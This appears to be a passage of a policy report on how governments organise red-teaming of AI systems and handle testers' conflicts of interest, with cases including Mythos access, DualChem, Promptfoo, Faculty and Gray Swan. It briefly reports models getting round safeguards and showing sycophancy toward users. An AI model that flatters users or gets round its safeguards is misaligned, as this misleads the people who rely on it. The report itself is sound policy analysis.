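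Europe had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 7 July the ECB gave euro zone banks until 31 October to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks, although the banks had no access to Mythos, as Canepa pointed out in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

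### Should the company or a public authority choose?

Speed is a strong reason to let the company choose. Some of Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew about it, while CISA waited until June. The developer also knows what its model can do, how many users its computers can serve and which security measures will keep the model from leaking. Large software vendors are a sensible first choice because one fix to a widely used browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it.

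Anthropic's choice of defenders may favour its business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models. Participants would pay for the model once their credits ran out, so Anthropic was also choosing future customers. It may still have chosen well, since any sensible list would include these three companies, but outsiders can't easily check who it turned down or why.

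The main argument for a public authority is that it could cover more organisations. A hospital serving 300,000 people, or a town's water company, would never meet a threshold of 100 million. If 1,000 small water companies use one vendor's control software, the vendor can qualify and then repair the software for all of them. But it can't fix a badly configured network at each plant or replace equipment too old to update. A public authority could send help to those plants even when there is no profit in it. By June about 200 organisations had joined Glasswing, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools.

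Public authorities have their own interests. The White House wanted to protect its own use of the model, and intelligence and military agencies can use the model's abilities to attack. A national government may also neglect foreign hospitals that run the same vulnerable software. An agency that wants the model for offensive work should at least not choose the defenders.

A public authority and the developer could divide the task. The authority would decide which sectors and regions need cover and publish its reasons. The developer would check whether each candidate can use the model safely and could refuse candidates for stated security reasons. Anthropic has suggested that an independent public-private body might eventually run such projects. Until one exists, a government could reserve some places for organisations too small to interest a developer and pay for specialists to help them with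 repairs.

### How much the two teams should tell each other

Once a government has both attackers and defenders, it must decide what each may know about the other during a test. With full separation, the red team works without inside help and the defenders do not know a test is under way. The European tests of banks depend on this secrecy. In a joint exercise, the teams share information and the defenders fix problems during the test.

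In the 2025 tests of safeguards, the developers worked with the testers. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily contact with the institutes at critical times. Anthropic gave testers its list of known weaknesses, and OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. These conditions helped the testers find flaws that ordinary attackers would have struggled to discover, but they also made the tests a poor guide to how often real attacks would succeed.

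| Question | Full separation | Joint exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Do the defenders notice an attack? | Yes, it can measure this | No, because they expect one |
| How quickly do they respond? | Yes, under realistic conditions | Only how quickly they repair a reported flaw |
| How many flaws are there, and in which part? | Poorly, because much time goes on getting in | Better, because testers can examine each part |
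| Does a repair work? | Only in a later test | Yes, often within days |
| What could an outsider achieve? | Fairly well, if the red team is good | Poorly, because testers have inside help |

A joint exercise can also make fixes look better than they are. OpenAI used the same set of UK AISI's attacks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. This shows that it had dealt with those attacks, but not how well it would handle new ones. The test authority can withhold some attacks to check this. If the red team finds 30, the authority might give the defenders 20 and keep 10. Defenders who then block all 20 but only 4 of the other 10 have mostly learned to recognise the examples they were given.

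An office that wants both kinds of evidence should run the separated test first, because defenders can't forget what they learn when the teams work together. It should then bring the teams together to find and repair as much as they can, and finally have a new red team attack the repaired system. During the separated test, a few people outside both teams must know what is happening so they can stop the test if it threatens a real service and tell the red team's activity from a genuine attack.

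If the office can pay for only one exercise, a joint exercise is usually better value before launch, because the supplier can still redesign the assistant. Once caseworkers rely on the assistant every day, the office also needs to know whether anyone would notice an intruder, and it can learn that only if the defenders don't expect the test.

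## What counts as a conflict of interest in procurement law

A test result is hard to trust if the red team has something to gain from it. Under US procurement law, a firm has an organisational conflict of interest when its other work or interests may bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. A firm can have such a conflict without doing anything wrong, because the conflict depends on what the firm's position might lead it to do.

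### Three types of conflict

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most US government purchases, and its rules on organisational conflicts of interest have long been in subpart 9.5. Instruction 70, DARPA's internal policy on contractors, lists the four kinds of work that these rules single out: directing a system's engineering, writing specifications, providing evaluation services, and gaining access to other firms' confidential information.

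The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional body that hears complaints from losing bidders, sorted conflicts of interest into three types in its 1995 decision *Aetna Government Health Plans*. The case concerned a contract to manage health care for military families. A company that had helped the agency evaluate the bids belonged to the same corporate group as a subcontractor on the winning team. GAO upheld the complaint, seeing no reason to treat a firm and its affiliates differently when the concern is biased rules or biased judgement.

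A reform proposed in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), keeps the three types and defines them roughly as follows:

- **Biased ground rules:** while working on one government contract, a firm has or may have materially influenced the requirements, evaluation criteria or selection procedure for another.
- **Unequal access to information:** a firm has or may have information from the government that other potential bidders lack and that could help it win.
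- **Impaired objectivity:** a firm has or may have financial or other interests that give it a reason to be less than impartial, or something else may impair its objectivity in doing the work.

Biased ground rules and unequal access are unfair to rival bidders. Impaired objectivity mainly harms the government, which gets a judgement it can't rely on. This can happen even if only one firm bids.

Under the proposal, officials would need hard facts to find a conflict of interest. A firm would not have a conflict merely because earlier government work had made it better at the job, an edge known in the proposal as a "natural advantage".

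### Judging one's own products, or a rival's

Suppose the benefits office asks a security firm to red-team three AI assistants, A, B and C, before it buys one. The firm also sells the safety filter built into A, so its objectivity may be impaired. Each assistant has 20 flaws, and the firm finds one for every five hours of work. If it spends 10 hours on A and 40 hours each on B and C, it will report 2 flaws in A and 8 each in B and C. Every reported flaw is real, but the office will wrongly conclude that A is the safest. To discover the problem, the office would have to ask how the firm divided its time, because reproducing the findings would not expose it.

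GAO has decided at least two disputes in which a contractor would have been in a similar position. In *PURVIS Systems* (2004), the Navy needed a contractor to assess how well undersea warfare systems performed, and the winner and its competitors made such systems. In *Alion Science & Technology* (January 2006), the Defense Information Systems Agency had chosen ITT to analyse equipment that uses the radio spectrum, and ITT and its rivals made such equipment. GAO upheld both complaints because the agencies had not reasonably considered the conflict, and it did not require proof that either contractor had skewed a result.

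ITT ultimately kept the work. GAO rejected a second complaint later in 2006, after the agency had studied the conflict more closely and ITT had arranged for separate subcontractors to do the affected tasks.

A defence company that attacks a rival's drone for the government would be in much the same position as ITT. It might test its own products too gently and everyone else's unusually thoroughly. According to the 2025 proposal, one way to avoid such conflicts is to define the job so that it requires no subjective judgement from the contractor. This could work for a benchmark with fixed questions and automatic scoring, but it suits a red team badly because the team has to decide where to look, which leads to follow and when to stop.

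### What a red team learns on the job

Suppose the benefits office hires a firm to attack its current assistant, then a year later holds a competition to replace the assistant. The firm's red team has seen the network plans, the number of cases the assistant handles and the complaints from caseworkers. If the firm's parent company bids for the replacement, it may know better than the other bidders which features the office will value most.

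The parent's general experience with AI assistants would be a natural advantage, but the network plans would not, because the office supplied them to only one bidder. The red team's findings are harder to classify because the 2025 proposal defines unequal access in terms of information that the government provides, while a red team discovers flaws itself, using access that the government provides. The office can avoid this ambiguity by stating in the testing contract that all findings count as its confidential information.

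A separate problem is that a red team examining an unreleased model may learn the developer's trade secrets about how it was built. Under DARPA's sample conflict clause for firms that advise the agency, the contractor must agree to protect other companies' confidential data and obtain a written promise from each employee who sees it. That promise continues to bind employees after they leave the firm.

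### Writing the test: Scale AI and DualChem

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and testing services to companies and governments. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with CAISSI, which has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve useful or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected the questions and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

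Scale's arrangement with CAISSI, announced in February 2025, is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), not a funded cooperative agreement, so CAISSI does not pay Scale for the work. The idea for the partnership came from Scale's contacts with the centre, but the government chose chemistry as the first subject.

Whoever writes a benchmark can change the ranking through the mix of questions, without entering any false answers. Suppose model A correctly answers 70% of questions on designing molecules and 40% of those on making them, while model B does the reverse. With 400 design questions and 200 on making molecules, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. If the author swaps the proportions, B wins by the same margin, and an outside chemist might find either mix reasonable.

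The direction of any bias is also hard to guess. A developer would want its model to score high if an agency were choosing a chemistry assistant, but might prefer a low score if the government were measuring how much the model could help a poisoner.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the data is "held out", so that models will not have seen the questions before. A leak could distort the scores. If a developer obtained a representative 60 of the 600 questions and trained its model to answer them all correctly, a score of 50% would rise to 55%. But Scale, which wrote the questions, still has access to them, and it sells training data to developers.

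Meta, one of those developers, is also a large investor in Scale. In June 2025, four months after Scale and the government announced their agreement, Meta took a 49% non-voting stake for about $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI. Scale had already adapted Meta's Llama model for military and intelligence users, so it has supplied AI systems as well as tested them.

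The known facts show why a conflict is possible, but they do not show that one affected DualChem:

| Documented | Possible, but without public evidence |
|---|---|
| Scale developed the questions and does business with AI developers | Scale chose questions that favoured a customer |
| Scale says it has held the data back | Someone at Scale passed questions on or used them to shape training data |
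| Meta bought a large stake in Scale | Meta influenced the benchmark or saw it early |
| Scale has said publicly that it could build similar tests in other fields | DualChem's design gives Scale an advantage in a later competition |

DualChem also does not clearly meet the legal definition of biased ground rules. To do so, it would have to influence a government contract, and no agency is publicly known to have made a DualChem score a condition of a purchase. If an agency did, and Scale offered an AI system in that competition, the concern would be much stronger. However, the proposed definition covers influence that a firm gains while performing a government contract, and a CRADA is not a procurement contract.

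The FAR generally treats two companies as affiliates if one controls or can control the other, or if a third party controls both. Meta's 49% non-voting stake in Scale does not obviously give it control. The stake could still matter for impaired-objectivity conflicts, which cover financial interests more broadly. If Scale had to evaluate Meta's models for the government, the contracting officer could not reasonably ignore the stake.

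CAISSI could reduce the doubt by having people with no ties to Scale write a second, smaller set of questions, which Scale would not see. If the models' ranking differed sharply between the two sets, CAISSI would have reason to look more closely at how Scale chose its questions. Fenkell said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

### A reform that has stalled

Three agencies proposed new conflict-of-interest rules in 2011 but withdrew the unfinished proposal in 2021. Congress then tried to modernise the rules with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of 2022, after reports that McKinsey consultants had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid makers. The Act calls for clearer definitions, examples and standard contract clauses.

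The new reform is now almost four years old and still unfinished:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2022 | The Act becomes law |
| 15 January 2025 | The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA propose rules to carry it out |
| 11 September 2025 | The FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, releases an interim rewrite of Part 3 without those rules |
| 23 June 2026 | The Council proposes permanent versions of 20 parts, including Part 3 |
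| 18 September 2026 | The Council proposes versions of 16 more parts, including Part 9 |

The 2025 proposal would move the rules on organisational conflicts from Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics. But the Trump administration then began rewriting the whole FAR. According to the law firm Schwabe, the September 2025 rewrite of Part 3 left out the proposal, and the Council said it would handle the matter in a separate process.

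The June 2026 proposals do not seem to have revived the 2025 proposal, which would have dropped the word "personal" from the title of Part 3. Both Schwabe and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* describe Part 3 as dealing with improper practices and *personal* conflicts of interest, meaning those of individual people.

No final rule had appeared by autumn. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's running record, lists only proposals up to late September, with a last set expected before the end of the year. Comments on the September proposals closed on 19 October, and Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) gives no date for final versions. An agency drafting a red-team contract should therefore check the text in force that week and write its conflict terms in full instead of relying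 on a reference to subpart 9.5.

The 2025 proposal is still useful as a model for those terms. It would let a contracting officer name the types of client or industry relationship that could cause a conflict, and bidders would have to disclose any they had. For example, a red-team firm might have to list the AI developers it works for. The firm would also have to report any conflict that arose during the contract, such as a new investment by a developer whose model it was testing.

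One of the examples the 2022 Act calls for is a consulting firm whose employees advise a regulator while also working for a private client that the regulator oversees. A tester who helped the European AI Office assess a model while also advising the model's developer would be in the same position. The example fits CAISSI less exactly because CAISSI does not regulate companies.

The proposal also has exemptions that could matter for AI. It would not apply to purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold, normally $350,000, so it would not cover a $100,000 red-team exercise. It would also exempt purchases of commercial products, which might include an off-the-shelf automated attack tool. A prime contractor would not have to pass the disclosure clause on to subcontractors that supply commercial services, so a specialist AI firm that does most of the testing as a subcontractor could have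 fewer duties than the prime contractor.

Even a completed reform might not be permanent. In June 2026 the Council proposed that FAR sections not required by statute expire after four years unless it renews them. The definitions Congress ordered should survive, but details that go beyond the Act could lapse.

### Agreements outside the procurement rules

The FAR's conflict rules apply to procurement contracts, but a government can also engage testers in ways that are not purchases:

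| Route | Do the FAR conflict rules apply on their own? | What can take their place |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Yes | |
| Other transaction | Generally no | Terms that the agency writes into the agreement |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | No | Federal rules on financial assistance and the agency's own conflict policy |
| CRADA | No | Terms of the agreement, and conduct rules for the agency's staff |
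| Unpaid voluntary agreement | No | Whatever the two sides agree |

Grants and cooperative agreements fall under a separate federal framework, which requires agencies to have a conflict-of-interest policy and recipients to disclose possible conflicts in writing. Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* reports that the White House budget office proposed sweeping revisions to this framework in May, so it may also change.

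The law on CRADAs asks agencies to review their employee conduct rules for conflicts of interest, such as when an official negotiates an agreement with a former business partner. It doesn't provide a general test for the outside company's conflicts, so CAISI would have to write one into the agreement.

An agency can, however, extend the FAR's rules beyond contracts. DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* apply to all its broad agency announcements and require every bidder to disclose possible conflicts under subpart 9.5 and submit a plan for dealing with them. DARPA decides only later whether a winner will get a contract or another kind of agreement. A university that hopes for a cooperative agreement must therefore meet the same requirements as a defence company that expects a contract.

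### DARPA and IARPA separate advisers from performers

DARPA also has a stricter rule, which bars anyone from advising the agency while working as a performer. The ban covers subcontractors too, and only the deputy director can waive it, in writing. It kept most government-sponsored research centres out of SABER's competition. DARPA has good reason for the ban, since its advisers may handle rivals' proposals and see plans and budgets before others do.

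Bidders must disclose any such advisory work that is ongoing or ended less than a year before the proposal. DARPA may reject a bidder that fails to disclose a conflict. It examines a bidder's plan for dealing with a conflict only if it would otherwise fund the proposal. A firm that helped write a call for research can't do the research. A firm may switch from adviser to performer, but its employees must then stay out of any programme in which the firm was significantly involved before.

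Independent testers get more freedom. DARPA defines independent verification as work by an organisation technically, managerially and financially separate from the product's developer. Such a tester is ordinarily barred only from doing research in the programme it tests. For example, it could check one drone project's software while developing software for another. This narrow ban keeps more skilled testers available, but a firm may want a rival's technology to look bad even if the two never work in the same programme.

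IARPA, which ran the TrojAI contest, made similar distinctions in its 2009 guidelines, *Approach to Managing Organizational Conflicts of Interest*. An organisation that gives the agency general advisory support, even as a subcontractor, can't be a performer in any IARPA programme. Performers include holders of grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions, so the organisation can't take part under those arrangements either. A technical consultant's employer is barred only from the programme concerned and possibly its successors, though it needs a waiver to work on others.

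Under the guidelines, government-sponsored research centres can't compete with private firms for IARPA's research money, because they have unusual access to official and commercial secrets. IARPA can still fund them directly for work the private sector can't provide. Their role as TrojAI's examiners fits this policy.

### What the bans leave open

Neither agency's ban mentions attackers or defenders. Suppose a company builds a drone's navigation software in one DARPA programme and develops attacks on drones in another. It is a performer in both and an adviser in neither, so the special bans do not stop it from attacking its own product:

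| Two roles held by one firm at the same time | DARPA | IARPA |
|---|---|---|
| General adviser to the agency and red-team performer | Forbids it without high-level approval | Forbids it, with rare exceptions |
| Technical consultant on a programme and performer in it | Ordinarily forbids it | Forbids it |
| Red-team performer and builder of the system under test | No specific ban | No specific ban |

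The general rule on impaired objectivity may still apply to a company that attacks a system it helped to build, because the company has a stake in the result. But someone has to notice the conflict, and a bidder in SABER might not have known about it, because DARPA did not name the blue teams in its call. SABER's limits on multiple bids do not address this conflict, because they separate the developers of attacks from the integrator, and both belong to the red team.

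The company would want its attack tools to score well, but a devastating attack could embarrass its navigation business. It might respond by concentrating on weaknesses in the parts of the drone that other companies made. DARPA could find out about such a conflict by giving the shortlisted bidders a confidential list of the systems under test and asking each to declare whether it, or any company in its group, builds, supplies, defends or invests in any of them.

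### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public buyers to take reasonable steps to identify conflicts and keep them under review. The duty covers people who act for the buyer or influence its decisions, which can include outside consultants. The buyer must prepare a conflicts assessment before it advertises the contract. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that can't be avoided, the buyer must exclude that supplier.

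A British benefits office would have to consider a red team's commercial ties if it used the team's report to choose between AI assistants. The Act is a weaker guide when the test is purely for research, because its conflict duties concern procurement decisions.

EU law has a concept close to the American one of impaired objectivity. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, a buyer may treat a bidder as lacking the professional ability to do the work if the buyer has established that the bidder has conflicting interests that could harm its performance. The EU institutions follow a similar rule on "professional conflicting interests" in their own purchases. Unlike the American type of conflict based on unequal access, this concept does not depend on an unfair advantage over other bidders.

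The word "may" gives the buyer a lot of discretion. In 2020 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the Commission's decision to hire the investment company BlackRock for a study on sustainability rules for banks. BlackRock had investments that such rules could affect. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have examined the possible conflict more rigorously and asked it to make the rules clearer. The European AI Office would have to make a similar judgement if a bidder for its testing work also advised a company whose models the bidder would have to test.

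## Should one firm attack and defend?

DARPA and IARPA keep advisers apart from performers, but neither specifically forbids a company from attacking a system that it also builds or defends. A government has good reason to add that ban when it will use the test to make a decision, such as which assistant the benefits office buys. It has much less reason to exclude every firm that sells defences to anyone, because that would remove many capable attackers.

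### The argument for keeping the roles apart

The argument has three premises:

1. A firm that sells defences loses business when it exposes flaws in its own work.
2. A red team makes many choices that the buyer cannot fully observe.
3. The buyer cannot cheaply repeat the test.

If all three hold, the firm has a motive to find less than it could, and the buyer is unlikely to notice.

A firm does not always lose by exposing its own flaws, however. AI developers routinely attack their own models before release, since a flaw costs less to repair before customers depend on the product. But if a report of the flaw reaches the benefits office a week before it chooses a supplier, the firm can lose the sale. A firm therefore loses by exposing flaws in tests that inform a purchase or a public judgement, and mostly does not in private tests during development. The Bradford Era (2024) quoted Zico Kolter,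 a Carnegie Mellon professor who had just joined OpenAI's board, as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing."

Good records let the buyer see more of what a red team does. The office can log every prompt, and an AI agent that carries out attacks can leave a complete record of its steps. But a log doesn't show the attacks that the team considered and dropped. An engineer who has spent two years on a filter may sincerely believe that a certain attack on it isn't worth trying. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even when they do not intend it.

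Software has also made some tests easier to repeat. Once a red team has handed over its attacks, the office can rerun them in an afternoon. This checks the flaws that the team reported, but the office needs another team with its own ideas to find the ones it left out. For a military vehicle, it also needs the vehicle, the test range and the cleared staff again, for at least a week in SABER's case. Repeating a test is much more practical for a chatbot that anyone can attack from a laptop than for a drone.

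### What silence costs the firm

A simple model shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Suppose a security firm finds a flaw in a filter that it sells. Reporting the flaw costs the firm L in future business. If it stays silent, a second team finds the flaw with probability q, and the firm then loses K through cancelled contracts, penalties and damage to its name. The expected cost of silence is qK, so the firm has a financial reason to report when

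qK > L

With L = $2 million and K = $5 million, q must exceed 2/5, or 0.4:

| Chance that a second team finds the flaw | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 million | Stay silent |
| 25% | $1.25 million | Stay silent |
| 40% | $2 million | No difference |
| 60% | $3 million | Report |
| 80% | $4 million | Report |

A 40% chance is hard to reach. If the office repeats only a random half of its tests, the second team has to find 80% of the flaws. Two extra teams that each had an independent 25% chance would together have a chance of about 44%, but they may share blind spots, so the true figure would probably be lower. Planted flaws work well in a trial of outside teams but help less here, because the firm that wrote the filter may recognise changes to its own code.

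The model assumes that the firm has found the flaw. A firm can also avoid looking, so that it has nothing to hide. Even a firm that did find the flaw can claim to have missed it, and often nobody can disprove this. If the office penalised only proven concealment, and could prove it only half the time, q would have to exceed 0.8. Penalising every missed flaw would deal with this problem, but it would also punish honest teams, which would raise their prices or stop bidding.

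Some omissions make the model too pessimistic. Many testers would report a flaw even if doing so hurt their employer, and one who objected to keeping quiet could go to the government. Criminals and hostile states also look for flaws, so if a product stays on sale for years, the chance that somebody eventually finds the flaw may be far higher than the chance that one second team does. However, a manager who expects to have changed jobs by then may not care.

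The model also leaves out harm to the public. A flaw that exposes thousands of case files could do far more harm than the firm's $2 million loss, so the office should give the firm more than just enough reason to report it. Besides staying silent or reporting the flaw honestly, the firm could report it but describe it as minor.

### When bad news is good for business

A firm that sells filters for AI assistants gains if its red-team report frightens the government office that hired it into buying one. Inventing a flaw would be risky, because the office can try to reproduce whatever the firm reports. Exaggerating the severity of a real flaw is easier. Suppose the firm finds 10 real flaws and rates 6 of them critical, when a reviewer with no stake in the sale would rate only 2 that way. The office could reproduce all 10 and still may spend $300,000 on a filter it doesn't need.

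A firm that both attacks and defends may understate the flaws in products that contain its own filter and exaggerate the flaws in products that don't. These biases do not cancel out, because both make the firm's filter look better than it is.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators sell neither repairs nor advice to the companies they evaluate. They draw on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that bars financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit. A government could similarly use its contract to bar its red team, for a year or so, from selling it products that fix the flaws the team finds. The contract should still require the team to explain each flaw and suggest a repair at no extra charge, so that the government gets the full benefit of the team's expertise.

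### What the government loses by separating them

A strict rule shrinks an already small pool of testers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, few people are qualified to evaluate AI, and they overlap heavily with the staff of the leading developers and the evaluators those developers hire. Suppose ten firms could test the benefits assistant and seven of them also sell defence services. A ban on any defence business would leave three firms, all of which might be busy. A ban on firms with a stake in this assistant or its competitors might leave eight. Kalkar and colleagues also see a danger in the overlap, because people who share professional and social circles may share assumptions about which risks matter.

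Knowledge of attacks also improves defences. Promptfoo makes software for red-teaming AI applications. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Promptfoo uses the flaws its scans find to write or update rules that block harmful inputs and outputs in live use. A separate defender would have to wait for the red team's report, understand it and write the rules itself. But if one firm makes both the scanner and the rules, they may have the same gaps. A second scan that found no flaws would then show only that the rules stop the attacks the scanner tests for.

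Faster repair is a weaker reason to combine the roles. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day after a separate organisation, CAISI, attacked it. This shows that a flaw found by outsiders can be repaired quickly if the two teams share what they know. Nobody ran the same test with one firm in both roles, so we can't tell from this case which arrangement is faster.

SABER separates the teams more strictly. DARPA told bidders that the red team would pass on its findings but have no back-and-forth with the blue team. A government that wants quicker repairs could allow more contact between the teams without letting one firm do both jobs. But sharing information doesn't create more experts, so the shortage of them remains the best reason to tolerate some overlap.

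### One company in both roles

If a firm defends a system, the government should not also hire it to attack that system in a test that affects a purchase, a payment or a public claim about safety. The EU's rules for banks bar a red-team firm from doing defensive work for the same bank at the same time. The defending firm can still test its own work during development and give its results to the outside team as a starting point.

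Large companies may reply that their attackers and defenders work in separate divisions. SABER treated any unit with its own government registration number as a separate bidder. That makes proposals easy to count, but a separate number is little evidence that a unit's incentives are independent of its parent company's. Suppose a red-team division earns $1 million from a contract and finds a flaw that will cost its sister division $2 million in sales. The red-team division may want to report the flaw to build a reputation for thoroughness, but the parent company collects both divisions' profits and would prefer that the flaw go unreported.

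The government needs to know whether the parent company can influence the testers through pay, promotion or the right to edit their report. If the head of the red team receives a bonus based on the whole group's profit, registering the team as a separate company does not remove the conflict of interest.

### Rivals as testers

A defence company that attacks a rival's drone wants to find flaws, and the government can try to reproduce any it reports. The company can be a useful extra attacker, as long as the government isn't comparing the two companies' products.

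A company testing a rival's drone may still hold back. If both drones use similar software to interpret camera images, they may share a weakness, and reporting it would expose the company's own drone too. The company would also learn how its rival's drone works, which could help it in the next competition. Knowing this, the rival may hand over as little information as it can, making the test shallower.

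In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of each other's publicly available models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called this a rare collaboration between rivals. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be in line with its own models but raised concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model Anthropic tested except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

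Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to praise o3, so its praise is fairly credible. Its criticism of GPT-4o could have helped it win customers, so a careful buyer would want confirmation from someone else. There is some confirmation for GPT-4.1. VentureBeat reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and resisted attempts to get round their safeguards. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting a weakness in its own product.

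Regular mutual testing would create a different problem, because two companies that expect to test each other every year may each go easy in the hope of getting the same treatment, even if they never discuss it. A government that relied on such tests should add a team with no model of its own to sell. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and wants independent assessment instead. Testing by a rival is better than self-reporting, but it isn't independent in her sense.

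### Promptfoo: a laboratory buys a tester

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build Promptfoo's red-teaming tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business AI agents. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using those tools.

Suppose the benefits office had hired Promptfoo that January to compare three assistants, one of which ran on an OpenAI model. Two months later, its neutral tester would have been about to join one of the suppliers. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would remain open source and keep supporting models from many developers, and that the team would continue to serve its customers. These promises are useful but do not settle who at OpenAI may see a customer's test results for a competitor's model. The newsletter TinyFish noted that nobody had announced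 a firewall between the open-source project and OpenAI's own product.

Since the code is open, a customer can keep using the version it had before the sale. This protects the customer from unwelcome changes for a while, but an attack tool soon becomes outdated if nobody updates it.

TinyFish also reported that Promptfoo's default grader, the AI model that judges whether an attack has worked, already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. A conflict of this kind can therefore arise without a change of ownership, and it can distort results even if nobody cheats. Suppose assistant A runs on the same model as the grader and gives 100 harmful answers, while assistant B runs on a different model and gives 80. If the grader detects 70% of the harmful answers from A and 90% of those from B, it will count 70 for A and 72 for B, making A look slightly safer even though it gave more harmful answers.

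The office can check for this by having people grade a random sample of answers from each assistant without knowing which assistant produced them. It can also use a grader from a company with no model in the comparison. If the software that writes the attacks also runs on a competitor's model, the competitor may be able to see the attacks, and its safeguards may stop the model from writing the most dangerous ones. A red team should name every outside model that its tools use and say what each one does.

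### Faculty: a government tester with other business

Faculty, a British AI company, has run tests for UK AISI since 2023. Its government contracts, including work for the health service and the education department, were worth at least £26.6 million, according to Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. The Guardian (2025) reported in January that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones and reselling OpenAI's models.

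Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the paper that a company with such a broad range of AI work had to explain how it kept its advice to the institute unbiased and how it avoided exploiting what it learned there. The responsible government department declined to discuss individual contracts, so outsiders could not judge whether the contracts addressed these concerns.

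Faculty's resale business seems a more direct conflict than the drone work that made the headlines, because a bad finding about an OpenAI model could hurt a company that resells it. A bad finding about a chatbot would not obviously hurt sales of drone software. The drone work would matter more if Faculty used the models it tested, or if its work at the institute revealed weaknesses that helped its military projects.

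Military clients may even see the combination as an advantage. Faculty's van der Lem told Sifted that many people who got in touch after the story had "treated it as an advert".

A business partner of Anthropic then bought Faculty. In December 2025 Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture announced a business group devoted to Anthropic's Claude models and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Four weeks later Accenture said it would buy Faculty, whose customers, according to The Stack (2026), included OpenAI and the UK Ministry of Defence. Accenture completed the purchase on 16 March 2026 and made Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its own chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026).

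In September, Faculty took on leading a team that would red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation, which raises a separate question about independence.

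Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially, but it could still lose money by reporting a serious flaw in Claude, because its clients might hesitate to buy the Claude projects it sells. A government should therefore ask what a candidate would lose by reporting a serious flaw, as well as whether it could survive without the developer's business.

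If UK AISI still uses Faculty, it could give the firm work on models that neither Faculty nor Accenture sells. It could also have Faculty build test tools and let others judge the results. Anthropic has a partial safeguard, since it also works with METR and SecureBio as outside evaluators.

### People with two roles

A company can be formally independent of an AI developer even if one of its leaders has a tie to that developer. According to Datadog's speaker biography *Zico Kolter*, Kolter is a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, and he also chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. Gray Swan ran the public contests against AI agents, which have compared OpenAI's models with its competitors'.

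The tie could bias results in OpenAI's favour, and it could make other developers reluctant to show Gray Swan their unreleased models. There is some evidence against favouritism. In 2023 Kolter and the team behind Gray Swan showed how to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, according to The Bradford Era. The most resistant model in Gray Swan's follow-up contest came from Anthropic. However, the 2023 work came before Kolter joined OpenAI's board, and one contest is weak evidence. Kolter could reduce the doubt by staying out of Gray Swan's decisions about tests that include OpenAI's models, and out of any OpenAI decision to hire Gray Swan.

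A government's own staff can have such ties too. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. The announcement says he will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations.

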